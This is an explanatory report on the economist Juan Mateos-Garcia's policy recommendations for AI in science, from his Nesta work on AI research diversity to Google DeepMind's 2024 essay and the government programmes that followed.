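# Juan Mateos-Garcia's policy recommendations for AI in science

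## Who is Juan Mateos-Garcia, and what did he recommend before joining Google DeepMind?

Juan Mateos-Garcia is an economist who studies innovation, particularly how artificial intelligence (AI) develops and affects science and the economy. He has a master's degree in science and technology policy from the University of Sussex, and the X profile of Mateos Garcia (2023) lists two earlier affiliations: SPRU, the university's science policy research unit, and Nesta, a British foundation that studies and supports innovation. He was Director of Data Analytics at Nesta. By 2023 he had moved to Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, where his title in May 2025 was impact data analyst. According to Kellogg's *AI in Science* (2025), the notice of a seminar he gave at Northwestern University's business school, he uses data science to track how people adopt AI and the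 effects of that adoption.

*A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which Mateos-Garcia wrote with four others, is the fullest statement of his views on AI for science, meaning the use of AI systems to do or speed up scientific research. It sets out what governments and research funders should do about AI for science. His work at Nesta was mostly about research on AI itself, and what governments can sensibly do about a technology that develops faster than their knowledge of it.

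### Evidence before intervention

Mateos-Garcia set out his general view in a 2020 Nesta blog post, *Better intelligence about artificial intelligence*. He cited Stanford researchers who had just used machine learning to make battery-design experiments thirty times more productive. He thought AI might be the latest general purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology such as electricity that keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy and leads to further inventions. He also warned of systems with no causal understanding of the world, discrimination by systems trained on biased data, and economies of scale that could lock everyone into whichever technique is most competitive today. Engineers can build AI in different ways, with different downsides for different people. He did not expect markets to choose well among them on their own, so he saw a case for governments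 to steer AI's development.

Governments know too little to steer technology well. Mateos-Garcia cited Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that by the time anyone knows enough about a technology to intervene in it, it is generally too late. A government that picks techniques to fund may also distort research or fall under the influence of interested companies. Some think tanks had therefore concluded that the state should not intervene.

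His own proposal was for governments to pay for better evidence about the state and direction of AI, which he called a "no-regret activity". The money is well spent under either approach, since an interventionist government needs the evidence to choose what to support, and a hands-off government needs it to monitor the market. The proposal is hard to disagree with because it postpones the choice between the two approaches. That is also its weakness, because AI becomes harder to steer in the meantime, as Collingridge's argument implies. To reduce the delay, Mateos-Garcia suggested using software to sort job advertisements, open-source code and preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review), which reveal activity almost as it happens.

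He also thought that most existing indicators measured the wrong thing. A count of papers or patents doesn't show whether money goes to the dominant technique or to alternatives, who takes part in the research, or how much companies influence its direction. It can also mislead. An earlier Nesta analysis found that including papers that used older methods, far from the frontier, made China's lead over the European Union look smaller than it was. Another found that women made up only 12% of AI preprint authors, a share that had barely improved since the 1990s. He wanted researchers to coordinate such analyses, aim them at policymakers' needs, agree on what counts as AI, and automate data collection. One of his models was the Research on Research Institute, an international consortium of funders, academics and technologists that uses data and experiments to study how science is funded, organised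 and done. This field is often called metascience, and the 2024 essay returns to it.

### Did AI research become narrower?

The unfinished work listed in the blog post included measuring how companies' involvement in AI research relates to the range of ideas the field explores. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) took up this task in *A narrowing of AI research?* The technique at issue was deep learning, a form of machine learning in which layers of artificial neurons learn patterns from large, unstructured datasets such as images or text. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the links between the neurons to reduce prediction errors. Deep learning had driven most of the field's recent successes. It also needs large amounts of data and compute (the chips, data centres and running time used to train and run AI models), and large technology companies have plenty of both.

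Klinger and colleagues feared lock-in, in which a design can pull ahead for reasons that have little to do with its merits and then attract the skills, equipment and money that make it hard to abandon. Many of deep learning's key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical only with graphics processors, which engineers had developed for video games. Individual researchers also have good reason to join the leading approach even when the field would gain from someone developing an alternative, because whoever does so captures little of the benefit.

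They argued for keeping alternatives partly as insurance, in case the dominant design turns out to have serious defects, and partly because schools and hospitals have less data and less tolerance for error than advertisers. They added that new ideas often recombine old ones. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with older tree search methods.

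To find out whether the field was narrowing, they downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, the preprint site that most AI researchers use. They started with just under 89,000 papers from four subject categories that are clearly about AI, then added papers from other categories that used those four categories' typical vocabulary unusually often, for a total of about 100,000 AI papers. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together in the abstracts into 750 topics, and the team discarded 193 of these as generic or uninterpretable. The team could then describe each paper as a mixture of topics, and the field in any year by each topic's share.

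They used these shares to calculate three measures of thematic diversity, which is how widely research spreads over different topics and methods. Balance depends only on whether a few topics account for most of the research. For each pair of topics, the Rao-Stirling index multiplies together the two shares and the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. Two topics are distant if they seldom appear in the same papers. Weitzman's measure adds up distances without using the shares.

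An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose a field has three topics: computer vision, language processing and symbolic logic. Vision and language often appear together, so their distance is 0.2. Vision and logic are 0.9 apart, language and logic 0.8. If the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, the Rao-Stirling index is (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.204. Now let vision grow to 60%, at the expense of either logic or language:

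| Vision / language / logic | Concentration (sum of squared shares) | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 0.34 | 0.204 |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.46 | 0.114 |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 0.46 | 0.198 |

The field is equally concentrated in the last two rows, but the index falls by almost half when the outlying topic shrinks and barely changes when vision displaces only its close neighbour. Weitzman's measure is the same in all three rows because no topic has disappeared.

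On the real data, balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, then levelled off from 2017, even though the field was growing so fast that 60% of all the AI papers appeared after 2018. Weitzman's measure grew earlier and more smoothly, and in one version kept rising until a drop in 2020 that may only reflect incomplete data for that year. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, a different topic algorithm, and an equal sample of 1,000 papers from each year. They found broadly the same pattern, with a decline in some versions. Stagnation is therefore well supported, but they qualify the claim of a decline with "perhaps".

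Companies accounted for around 10% of all participations in AI research, ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse than the others on every measure. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, recommendation systems, online advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs. Academics did relatively more work on medical imaging, epidemics, and law and ethics.

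The comparison between individual organisations is less reliable. The team ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each one published and when. Companies were less diverse in 15 of the regressions, but the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only five. Universities such as MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley also had some of the narrowest profiles, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide.

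Papers with a company author also averaged 26 citations, against 14 for other papers, and the gap remained large after the team adjusted for topic and year. Company researchers collaborated most with elite American universities. Klinger and colleagues took this as a sign that a narrow group was steering a wider field, but acknowledged that they had not shown it. Their analysis is descriptive, so it does not establish whether companies changed what anyone else worked on, and it covers only research that people chose to publish as preprints.

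The paper also does not estimate the value of diversity. Some of the variety in academic AI research may reflect inertia, or a lack of the skills and machines needed to use better methods, in which case losing it would do no harm. The whole policy argument depends on the loss of diversity being harmful, which the paper supports only with theory and historical examples.

### Advice on keeping alternatives alive

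Klinger and colleagues therefore listed policy options without confidently recommending any of them. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger were more definite in *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, a later OECD essay based on the study. They compared the concentration on deep learning to putting all or most of one's money in a single stock, which may pay off but is unwise.

Universities are on average more diverse than companies, so the essay recommends more public funding for AI research, along with more trained people, computing infrastructure and data. A larger pool of talent would reduce the effect of the brain drain into industry, and public cloud computing would let academics work without a corporate partner. The essay also advises funders to look for projects outside the deep-learning mainstream and accept a good number of failures. A more socially diverse workforce might also bring in different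 ideas. However, the study found that the universities with the strongest AI departments are among the narrowest. Giving them money and chips without conditions could easily lead to more deep learning, so the advice to fund other methods is the most important part.

On the demand side, the essay proposes new datasets and benchmarks, the standard tests on which research teams compete. A benchmark that counted energy use, for example, would reward approaches that look second-rate when only accuracy is measured. The essay also proposes missions, public programmes that direct research at a large social problem, in the hope that work in fields poorly served by deep learning will lead to new techniques. Regulation could penalise environmental damage and risks to minority communities, which would give companies a reason to look at alternatives.

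Both texts describe the same obstacles. Politicians want growth and a competitive national industry soon, and the surest way to get them is to back what already works. Officials cannot easily tell a promising neglected idea from a bad one, and the researchers applying for funding know more about the quality of their ideas and have a strong incentive to oversell them. Public budgets are also small compared with those of technology companies. Klinger and colleagues concluded that funding alone would have little effect on the direction of AI unless governments also changed private firms' incentives.

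COVID-19 gave an early indication of how AI researchers respond to an urgent mission. In a report for Nesta, Mateos-Garcia, Stathoulopoulos and Klinger examined preprints on the disease and found that AI was persistently underrepresented. The data were fragmented, unreliable and sensitive, mistakes could be fatal, and doctors needed explanations that the best algorithms could not give. The AI researchers who did work on COVID-19 largely chose computer vision and biomedical applications, which were close to what they already knew. There was some evidence that they worked separately from medical and biological scientists.

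The quality of AI research on COVID-19 was also a worry. The papers drew comparatively few citations, and their authors tended to have weaker track records, with some coming from distant fields. The three recommended that researchers, policymakers and practitioners find ways to validate newcomers' contributions without shutting out new voices. They warned that preprints may not represent the whole research effort and that citations are a poor measure of quality. Still, the episode weakens the simple case for missions, because few problems have ever had more attention or urgency behind them, and the disciplines still did not come together.

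### The 2024 essay

By November 2024, Mateos-Garcia's focus had shifted from the health of AI research to the use of AI across the other sciences. Conor Griffin, Don Wallace, Juan Mateos-Garcia, Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli wrote *A new golden age of discovery* for people who make or influence science policy and funding decisions. They drew on more than two dozen interviews with experts, some from Google DeepMind's own scientific projects and some from outside, and, according to the Kellogg notice, on internal research with data about scientific publications. They want scientists to take up deep learning, whose dominance had troubled Mateos-Garcia at Nesta.

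Griffin and colleagues' leading example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Determining one structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000, while the AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they write from the perspective of a private laboratory, and much of their evidence consists of its successes. In May 2025 they removed a reference to a discredited study of AI in materials science and said they had missed the warning signs.

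Mateos-Garcia has since said little on the subject in his own name, and what he has said agrees with the essay. In posts on Bluesky, Mateos-Garcia (2025) welcomed a fellowship programme for metascience and AI as very much in line with the essay's recommendation on evidence. He also asked for more assessments of individual fields, like one that colleagues had helped produce on AI and antimicrobial resistance.

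The essay has four parts. Part A describes five opportunities for AI in science, from digesting the literature to searching huge spaces of possible solutions. Part B covers nine ingredients of a successful project, including the choice of problem, data and compute. Part C discusses risks to creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. Part D makes four policy proposals. The first is to "Define the 'Hilbert Problems' for AI in Science", named after the list of unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. The second, "Make the world readable to scientists", is about data. The other two are to "Teach AI as the next scientific instrument" and to "Build evidence and experiment with new ways of organising science".

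## Which problems, data and computing power should governments pay for?

Griffin and colleagues begin with the choice of problem because AI suits some scientific problems much better than others. They call a problem "AI-shaped" if it has a huge number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. In protein design, for example, a chain of 400 amino acids can have any of 20 standard types at each position, which allows 20^400 different proteins, a number with more than 500 digits. Laboratories could never test more than a tiny fraction of them, but a model trained on known proteins can suggest which ones to test.

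Even a problem with this shape may have to wait for data or methods. Google DeepMind's work on controlling fusion reactors, for example, drew on a new learning algorithm and a simulator that its partners in Lausanne had just built. If a problem is too hard, every attempt fails and researchers can't tell which came closest, so the experts interviewed for the essay preferred problems that yield intermediate results.

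### The call for "Hilbert problems"

Hilbert's 23 problems influenced much of the mathematics of the following century. Griffin and colleagues want governments, AI laboratories and science funders to produce an equivalent for AI in science through a public call. They suggested launching it at an international event such as the AI Action Summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Scientists and technologists would propose problems, and each submission would have to explain:

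- why the problem is important
- why it suits modern AI
- why others may be neglecting it
- which data are missing
- how to measure technical progress in the near term

A major new global fund would pay for work on the problems. The best ideas could also become competitions in which teams try to solve a problem with AI, using new datasets and benchmarks. One competition would be an AI for Science Olympiad for exceptional young people.

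The essay doesn't specify how large the fund should be, which countries should pay or who should choose what it supports. Hilbert could ignore such questions because he wrote his list himself and had no money to hand out, but a public fund has to answer them. The condition about neglect is the most useful of the five, since a government gains little by paying for what companies would do anyway. The others favour problems that already suit AI, which could draw money away from the rest of science.

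### Measuring progress

Competitions need a fair way to score the entries. Griffin and colleagues treat the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994, as the gold standard. Every two years, research groups predict protein structures and the organisers compare the predictions with unreleased experimental results, so a model can't have memorised the answers. CASP also created a community of researchers around one problem, which Griffin and colleagues concede is hard to replicate quickly.

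Most benchmarks lack this protection. Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers criticise and improve it, but the answers may leak into the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorised them. Griffin and colleagues see no perfect solution. They ask for new public benchmarks regularly and suggest third-party assessors, more competitions and letting scientists probe models in a more open-ended way. Third-party assessors look like the strongest of these ideas, because they could keep their questions private and would have no stake in the result.

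Scores can mislead even without leakage. Google DeepMind's weather team first improved its model against a few variables, such as surface temperature, and then checked it against more than 1,300 metrics based on the scorecard of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The team knew from earlier work that vague forecasts can do well on such metrics because of the "double penalty". Suppose, to take an invented case, that 10 mm of rain falls on one of ten squares on a map:

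| Forecast | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| 10 mm in the square next door | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 |
| 1 mm in every square | 81 + 9 = 90 |

The first forecast is nearly right and the most useful to anyone preparing for a storm, but it gets the worst score because it loses points once for the rain it missed and again for the rain it put in the wrong place. The team therefore also tested the model on practical tasks, such as predicting a cyclone's track.

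### Finding and building the data

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that researchers have determined by experiment. The archive dates from 1971 and held 172,816 structures by 2020, according to the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025). Griffin and colleagues attribute its quality to journals, which require researchers to deposit a structure before publishing it, and to the archive's professional curators, who developed standards for the data. Compulsory deposit is evidently not enough without curators. Many genetics researchers must also deposit their raw data, in the Sequence Read Archive, but its standards are inconsistent and users often have to reprocess the datasets before they can combine them.

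Governments can sometimes plan a useful dataset. In 2012 the Obama administration launched the Materials Project, a map of known and predicted materials. Google DeepMind later used it to predict 2.2 million new crystals. Simulations suggest that 380,000 of them are stable. But it is hard to know in advance which data will matter, and many breakthroughs have relied on resources that one enterprising person started. Daniel MacArthur, then at the Broad Institute, led the development of gnomAD, a dataset of human genetic variants that Google DeepMind later used to predict which mutations cause disease. The programmer Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer, and AI laboratories now use it to train their mathematics models.

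For this reason, Griffin and colleagues want both central planning and better rewards for the people who collect, clean and maintain data. Some laboratories throw away valuable experimental results for lack of stable funding to store them. Other good datasets go unused because their licences are restrictive, as in biodiversity, or because nobody has released them, as with data from decades of publicly funded fusion experiments.

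The second proposal is an international network of data observatories with long-term funding. Each would carry out quick "data stocktakes", in which a team of experts maps the data in one field, identifies datasets that need improvement or that scientists can't access, and draws up a wish list of new ones. Google DeepMind had already paid the organisation Climate Change AI to produce such a wish list, after an internal analysis suggested that fewer than 7% of papers in key environmental fields used AI. Governments would then make named organisations accountable for acting on the results. This last step matters most, because without it nobody would have to fill the gaps that the stocktakes find.

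The observatories would also plan new databases, including who would store and maintain them. One could hold the laboratory results that scientists now discard, and public funders could require grant recipients to deposit them. Others could come from digitising archives, as the UK government and the Natural History Museum are doing with a collection of more than 137 million items. Publicly funded research would be open by default where possible, so that scientists could use language models to extract data from it.

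Companies such as Google would also benefit from this free data. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and the free AlphaFold database shows that the public can benefit in return. But the essay suggests only that governments "could seek to co-fund" the most ambitious datasets with industry and philanthropy. A government could reasonably ask for more from companies that train commercial models on the data.

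### Computing power

At Nesta, Mateos-Garcia called for more public compute, but the 2024 essay focuses more on how much compute science needs. Some of the best protein-design models are small. Training a large language model takes a lot of compute, but scientists need much less to run one or to fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. Griffin and colleagues also want governments to compare AI with the method it would replace. Google DeepMind's internal analysis suggests that a full training run of AlphaFold 2 uses roughly as much energy as determining fewer than ten protein structures by experiment.

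They therefore advise governments to track how scientists use compute and to base forecasts on that. They endorse a proposal from the UK's Independent Review of compute for a dedicated body that would continually assess needs and advise on investment. They also want governments to pay for the engineers who manage access and keep the machines reliable, whom universities and public institutes often underfund. The advice is sound but gives no quantities, so a finance ministry would still have to decide how many chips to buy.

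### Fusion as a test of the idea

Google DeepMind tried a data stocktake itself in April 2026. Griffin, Wallace and Brown interviewed 25 experts about fusion energy, with a focus on the UK, for *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (2026). Mateos-Garcia did not co-write the paper, but he had asked for more assessments of this kind in January 2025.

Fusion reactors release energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together. This requires plasma, matter so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. Machines called tokamaks hold the plasma in place with magnets. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak at Culham in Oxfordshire, closed in 2023 after 40 years and left a huge store of data. Scientists could use such data to train models that predict disruptions, the plasma instabilities that often end experiments and damage machines. They could also train "surrogates", AI models that approximate a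 slow physics simulation in a fraction of the time.

The interviews covered three kinds of data:

- *Experimental data* are plentiful but mostly raw. Well-checked datasets may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand "shots", or test runs. Because shots are expensive, scientists tend to repeat what works, so the data cover a narrow range of conditions. Most datasets also come from a single machine.
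- *Simulation data* are scarce in the form that AI needs. A physicist usually runs a simulation to answer one question, whereas a surrogate needs many runs with varied settings. There is no standard procedure for producing them and no obvious place to store them.
- *Dark data* are the notes and know-how that never reach a database, such as a logbook entry recording that a strange reading came from a faulty sensor. Without them, a model may treat the fault as physics.

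Griffin, Wallace and Brown trace these problems to three "debts" that have built up over decades. The technical debt arose because the field spent its money on getting complex machines to work and neglected its data systems. The bureaucratic debt comes from overlapping owners and rules. Euratom, the EU's nuclear research community, funded JET, a European network called EUROfusion managed the science, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) ran the machine, so all three may have to agree before anyone releases the data. The human and cultural debt is a shortage of software engineers and data curators, and scientists' fear that outsiders will misuse imperfect data or criticise them for sharing it.

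The stocktake ends with eight recommendations:

1. Add data from MAST-U, UKAEA's current tokamak, to the open archive for its predecessor, MAST, and pay for at least five data engineers over two years.
2. Open at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028.
3. Hold a competition to predict disruptions in new experiments, perhaps with shots reserved for testing the models.
4. Expand a UKAEA platform on which experts use AI to label data.
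5. Modernise the main simulation codes so that they run on current chips and can produce training data.
6. Pay small teams to build well-documented surrogates and release the data behind them.
7. Have experts guide AI agents through a simulation code and record the know-how that comes out.
8. Create a test of how well language models understand fusion.

This is far more useful to a funder than a general appeal for open data. It shows, for example, that MAST and MAST-U have different rules because different public bodies paid for them, which a minister could decide to fix. But the projects have no cost estimates. The authors also wanted projects that a funder could complete within one or two years, and JET's data may not fit that limit because several European institutions would have to agree, which funding can't guarantee. The experts also disagreed about whether old data are worth the cost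 of rescuing, or whether the field should accept the loss and prepare future experiments properly.

Fusion was also a fairly easy test, because its research community is small and centralised and work on open data and common formats had already begun. Griffin, Wallace and Brown acknowledge that genomics, weather forecasting and food security look quite different. They chose magnetic fusion partly because Google DeepMind's fusion team works on it, which gives the company an interest in several of the recommendations.

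Since April, UKAEA has welcomed the stocktake and repeated its account of the obstacles, but has not committed to releasing anything. Its *Strategic Business Plan 2026-2029* (2026), published in July, allocates £125 million to AI computing at Culham, including £45 million for a supercomputer called Sunrise. The plan mentions an "emerging Fusion Data Commons" for sharing data, but it discusses JET only as a site to decommission and repurpose, and sets no target for JET's data. Five data engineers for two years would cost a small fraction of what Sunrise does, and without them there will be less data for training models on it.

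More is being done about the shortage of data from multiple machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency is developing a "data lake", where each institution keeps its own data but lists them in a shared catalogue. Gahle and Barbarino described the scheme in *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project* (2026), in the same month as the stocktake. In September, UKAEA and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory agreed to explore training models on data from MAST-U and a similar American tokamak (UKAEA, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026). The agreement is a declaration of intent, but it addresses a real weakness, since a model trained on one machine can fail on another.

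The older MAST data are already open, and IBM, UKAEA and a British computing centre used them to train TokaMind, a model of plasma behaviour that anyone can download. IBM Research's *Next-generation algorithms could move fusion from the lab to the grid* reports that TokaMind beat models trained separately for each task on nearly all of 14 tests. *An Open Data Service for Supporting Research in Machine Learning*, a journal paper from September 2025, proposed a common service for MAST, MAST-U and JET before the stocktake suggested opening the rest of the data.

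### What governments have adopted

The UK has come closest to the essay's programme. Its AI for Science Strategy of November 2025 commits up to £137 million to five areas: engineering biology, fusion, materials, medical research and quantum technologies. Several of the actions resemble the essay's advice:

| Subject | What the UK government promised |
|---|---|
| Choice of problem | National "missions", the first being to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030 |
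| Missing data | A call for dataset proposals with the charity Renaissance Philanthropy, and three to five pilots for collecting dark data |
| Deposit | Storage and curation of all useful data from facilities owned by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, by 2030 |
| Evaluation | Support for new "CASP-style" benchmarks |
| Compute | Awards of up to 1 million hours of chip time for large projects, and better careers for research engineers |

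The government chose its five areas from existing national strengths and industrial policy, whereas the Hilbert call would have asked scientists worldwide. The government also prioritises generating new data over repairing old data, with exceptions for irreplaceable records such as UKAEA's. The 2030 storage target applies to facilities that UKRI owns. UKAEA gets most of its money from the energy department, so the target would not by itself open the data from MAST-U or JET.

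The American programme, the Genesis Mission, is much larger. The White House launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, and it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion after a year. Companies had committed $2.5 billion, in forms such as compute and access to models.

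The mission's choice of projects has something in common with the Hilbert call, because the department invited applications from across the country (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). It received more than 5,000 proposals, according to Nvidia (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). By October it had 297 projects, by its own count (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). But applicants were largely responding to challenges that the government had set, and the mission's purpose is national.

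Money and data remain the mission's weak points. Wilkinson found that both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI. He has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission.

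None of this proves that the essay influenced either government. The British strategy cites it only in a footnote to a general remark that AI could transform scientific productivity. The strategy also uses the phrase "AI-shaped problems", which suggests that some of its language came from the essay. Google DeepMind has other ways to reach ministers, and three weeks after the strategy appeared, the company announced a partnership with the UK government on materials, fusion and an automated laboratory, as Fortune (2025) reported. But many of the shared ideas are older than the essay. Griffin and colleagues noted that the US Department of Energy had already recognised the potential of AI for science, and they took the idea of a compute advisory body from a British review.

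The two most distinctive institutions the essay proposed do not seem to exist. The Paris summit passed without the global Hilbert call or its fund, and neither these nor the international network of observatories had appeared by early December 2026. When Griffin, Wallace and Brown published their stocktake, they knew of no comparable list of fundable data projects for genomics, weather forecasting or food security. They hoped to support stocktakes in other fields, but did not repeat the proposal for permanent observatories to run them.

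## How should scientists be trained and research be organised?

Better data and more chips do little for scientists who don't know how to use AI, so Griffin and colleagues want science education to treat AI as an instrument, like the microscope. The number of scientific instruments has grown over the past half-century, but a shrinking share of scientists learn to develop them and use them well.

### Training

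The most urgent step is to train people who already do research, through short practical courses and fellowships. Griffin and colleagues suggest that governments aim to give every postgraduate science student access to an introductory course on AI, including the main tools in their own discipline, just as students now learn basic statistics. Basic courses would teach scientists to use large language models reliably for everyday tasks. More advanced courses would cover how to fine-tune a model on scientific data and how to check whether a model's test data have leaked into its training data.

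Griffin and colleagues give two existing programmes as models. The University of Cambridge's Accelerate Programme offers PhD students and postdoctoral researchers structured training in AI, while The Carpentries runs short courses in programming and data skills for research. Over the longer term, Griffin and colleagues want secondary schools to introduce pupils to AI's effects on science and universities to offer degrees that combine AI and science. Google DeepMind has already helped the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences develop a master's programme of this kind. Scholarships would support talented students who lack money, as the UK's BIG Scholarships do for high-school students who excel in the International Science Olympiads.

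Researchers seem to want more training. The publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries, according to Research Information's *Only 45 per cent of researchers have sufficient time for research*. InPublishing reported that 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

Courses won't remove every barrier, though. In June 2024 two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, surveyed their staff about AI. Chugunova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, analysed answers from 6,215 researchers. The most common reasons for limited use of AI were legal uncertainty, lack of knowledge and worries about data protection, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025). Courses can address the lack of knowledge,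 but employers have to tell staff what they may do with confidential data.

The UK government agrees that AI should become a core part of scientific training, "akin to statistics or the scientific method". But its only numerical target for training is to start at least 1,000 doctoral researchers over five years on programmes that combine AI with a science. That would produce specialists, whereas Griffin and colleagues also wanted a basic course available to every postgraduate. They give no evidence of how much such courses improve research, so a government that pays for them should measure the effect.

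Whoever runs training courses should also expect to rewrite them often. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 social scientists by the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run software themselves. A basic course designed in 2024 would mostly teach chatbots, which most of these researchers have already tried. The lesson on leaked test data should stay useful for longer, because scientists will have to judge whether an AI system's results are real whichever system they use.

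### Teams and careers

Even well-trained scientists may struggle to work with people from other fields, as Mateos-Garcia found in his earlier study of COVID-19 research. Griffin and colleagues distinguish multidisciplinary teams, whose members each keep their own discipline's approach, from interdisciplinary teams, whose members develop shared ideas and methods. AI projects in science usually start out multidisciplinary but need to become interdisciplinary to succeed.

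Their example is Ithaca, a Google DeepMind model that restores damaged ancient Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when they came from. Yannis Assael, who co-led the project, had to learn about epigraphy, the study of inscriptions, and the epigraphers had to learn how the model worked. A small team working on AlphaFold 2 concentrated on solving the problem and paid less attention to who would author which paper.

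Universities can't easily copy this, because academics' careers depend on publications and funders tend to judge applicants on their core expertise. Griffin and colleagues therefore recommend longer public grants that depend less on publishing. They also want better rewards for data curators, and career paths for people who connect disciplines, such as research engineers and programme managers. The UK strategy acknowledges shortages in all kinds of technical research jobs, and 27 universities and research institutes are working together to improve careers in them.

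This is good advice for building tools and datasets, where a funder can check whether the result works. It is harder to apply to open-ended research. Papers are a crude measure of progress, but a funder who ignores them needs another way to tell whether a team is making slow progress or none.

### Evidence about what works

The fourth proposal is the closest to Mateos-Garcia's own field, and it extends his 2020 case for better indicators. Governments know little about which scientists use AI best, how they do it and what stops the others. Economists and innovation researchers can find out, but their results may take years. Griffin and colleagues want a research mission that would quickly answer four groups of questions:

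- Where is the most valuable AI-enabled research taking place, and which organisations, people, datasets and evaluations make it possible?
- How much do scientists use and fine-tune language models, compared with more specialised AI, and how do they get access to them?
- How far does AI help or harm creativity, reliability, the environment and other aspects of science?
- How does AI change the way scientists see their jobs, and which gaps in skills or knowledge, or other barriers, prevent wider use?

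In February 2025, Mateos-Garcia welcomed a fellowship from the Sloan Foundation, an American charity, as in line with this proposal. The foundation offered postdoctoral researchers in the social sciences and humanities up to $250,000 over two years to study what AI means for science, according to its *Call for submissions*. It later spent $1.5 million on six fellows, according to its *Metascience & AI Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

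They belong to a group of 29 that the foundation funds with British and Canadian public bodies. UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science* lists the projects. Liangping Ding in Manchester is studying how AI affects the productivity, creativity, range of topics and careers of biomedical scientists, which covers much of the third and fourth groups of questions. Zihao Li in Glasgow is examining the copyright and privacy rules that hold back AI-driven research. Judging by their titles, few of the projects deal with the first group of questions, on where the best work happens and why. The fellowship programme was also an experiment in which applicants assessed one another, each reviewing eight to ten proposals.

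Among these funders' schemes with available figures, Britain's is the largest public programme. Its Metascience Unit, run jointly by the government and UKRI, has £49 million for 2026 to 2030 and will concentrate on AI until 2028, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*. Its methods include large randomised trials of how UKRI awards money. The unit has also commissioned a national survey on questions close to the essay's: how researchers use AI, what helps or hinders them, and how policy could support them (RAND Europe's *AI in research*). A second round of grants is for work on AI's effects across several sciences. British projects can receive up to £250,000 each, and UKRI's *Metascience research grants* gives a limit of £350,000 for international ones.

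The research now has funding, but it is still slow. The German researchers answered their survey in June 2024, and the journal paper appeared in 2026, by which time AI agents had become far more capable. Projects from the second British round could start as late as 1 December 2026 and run for two years, so some may not finish until the end of 2028.

Data from AI companies could shorten the wait. In December 2024 Mateos-Garcia praised Clio, Anthropic's system for sorting users' conversations into topics while protecting their privacy, because it produces evidence about how people use AI. Google DeepMind also studies the use of its scientific models through citations and interviews. But companies decide what to study and publish, and they have products to sell. Governments could ask AI companies to give independent researchers regular access to their data in return for the public data and contracts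 the companies want.

### New kinds of institution

Griffin and colleagues also want governments to use AI as an opportunity to try new ways of organising research. One is the focused research organisation (FRO), a body that tackles a single scientific problem too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Their example is the organisation that maintains and expands Lean, the language for checking proofs. It began in July 2023 with a five-year mission, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*. Griffin and colleagues also suggest interdisciplinary AI institutes for subjects such as climate and food security, and bodies that give scientists more freedom to take risks.

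Convergent Research is the American non-profit that launches most FROs. Its founders, Marblestone and Gamick, describe what they have learned in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025). They looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could complete in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. One FRO, E11 Bio, is trying to make mapping a brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

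The founders found recruitment easier than they had feared, but planning harder. They first set fixed numerical milestones years ahead, and research seldom kept to them. Teams now have a firm long-term aim and change their short-term goals several times a year, with agreed points at which to consider stopping. The founders also learned that a working prototype isn't enough, because other scientists have to adopt the tool.

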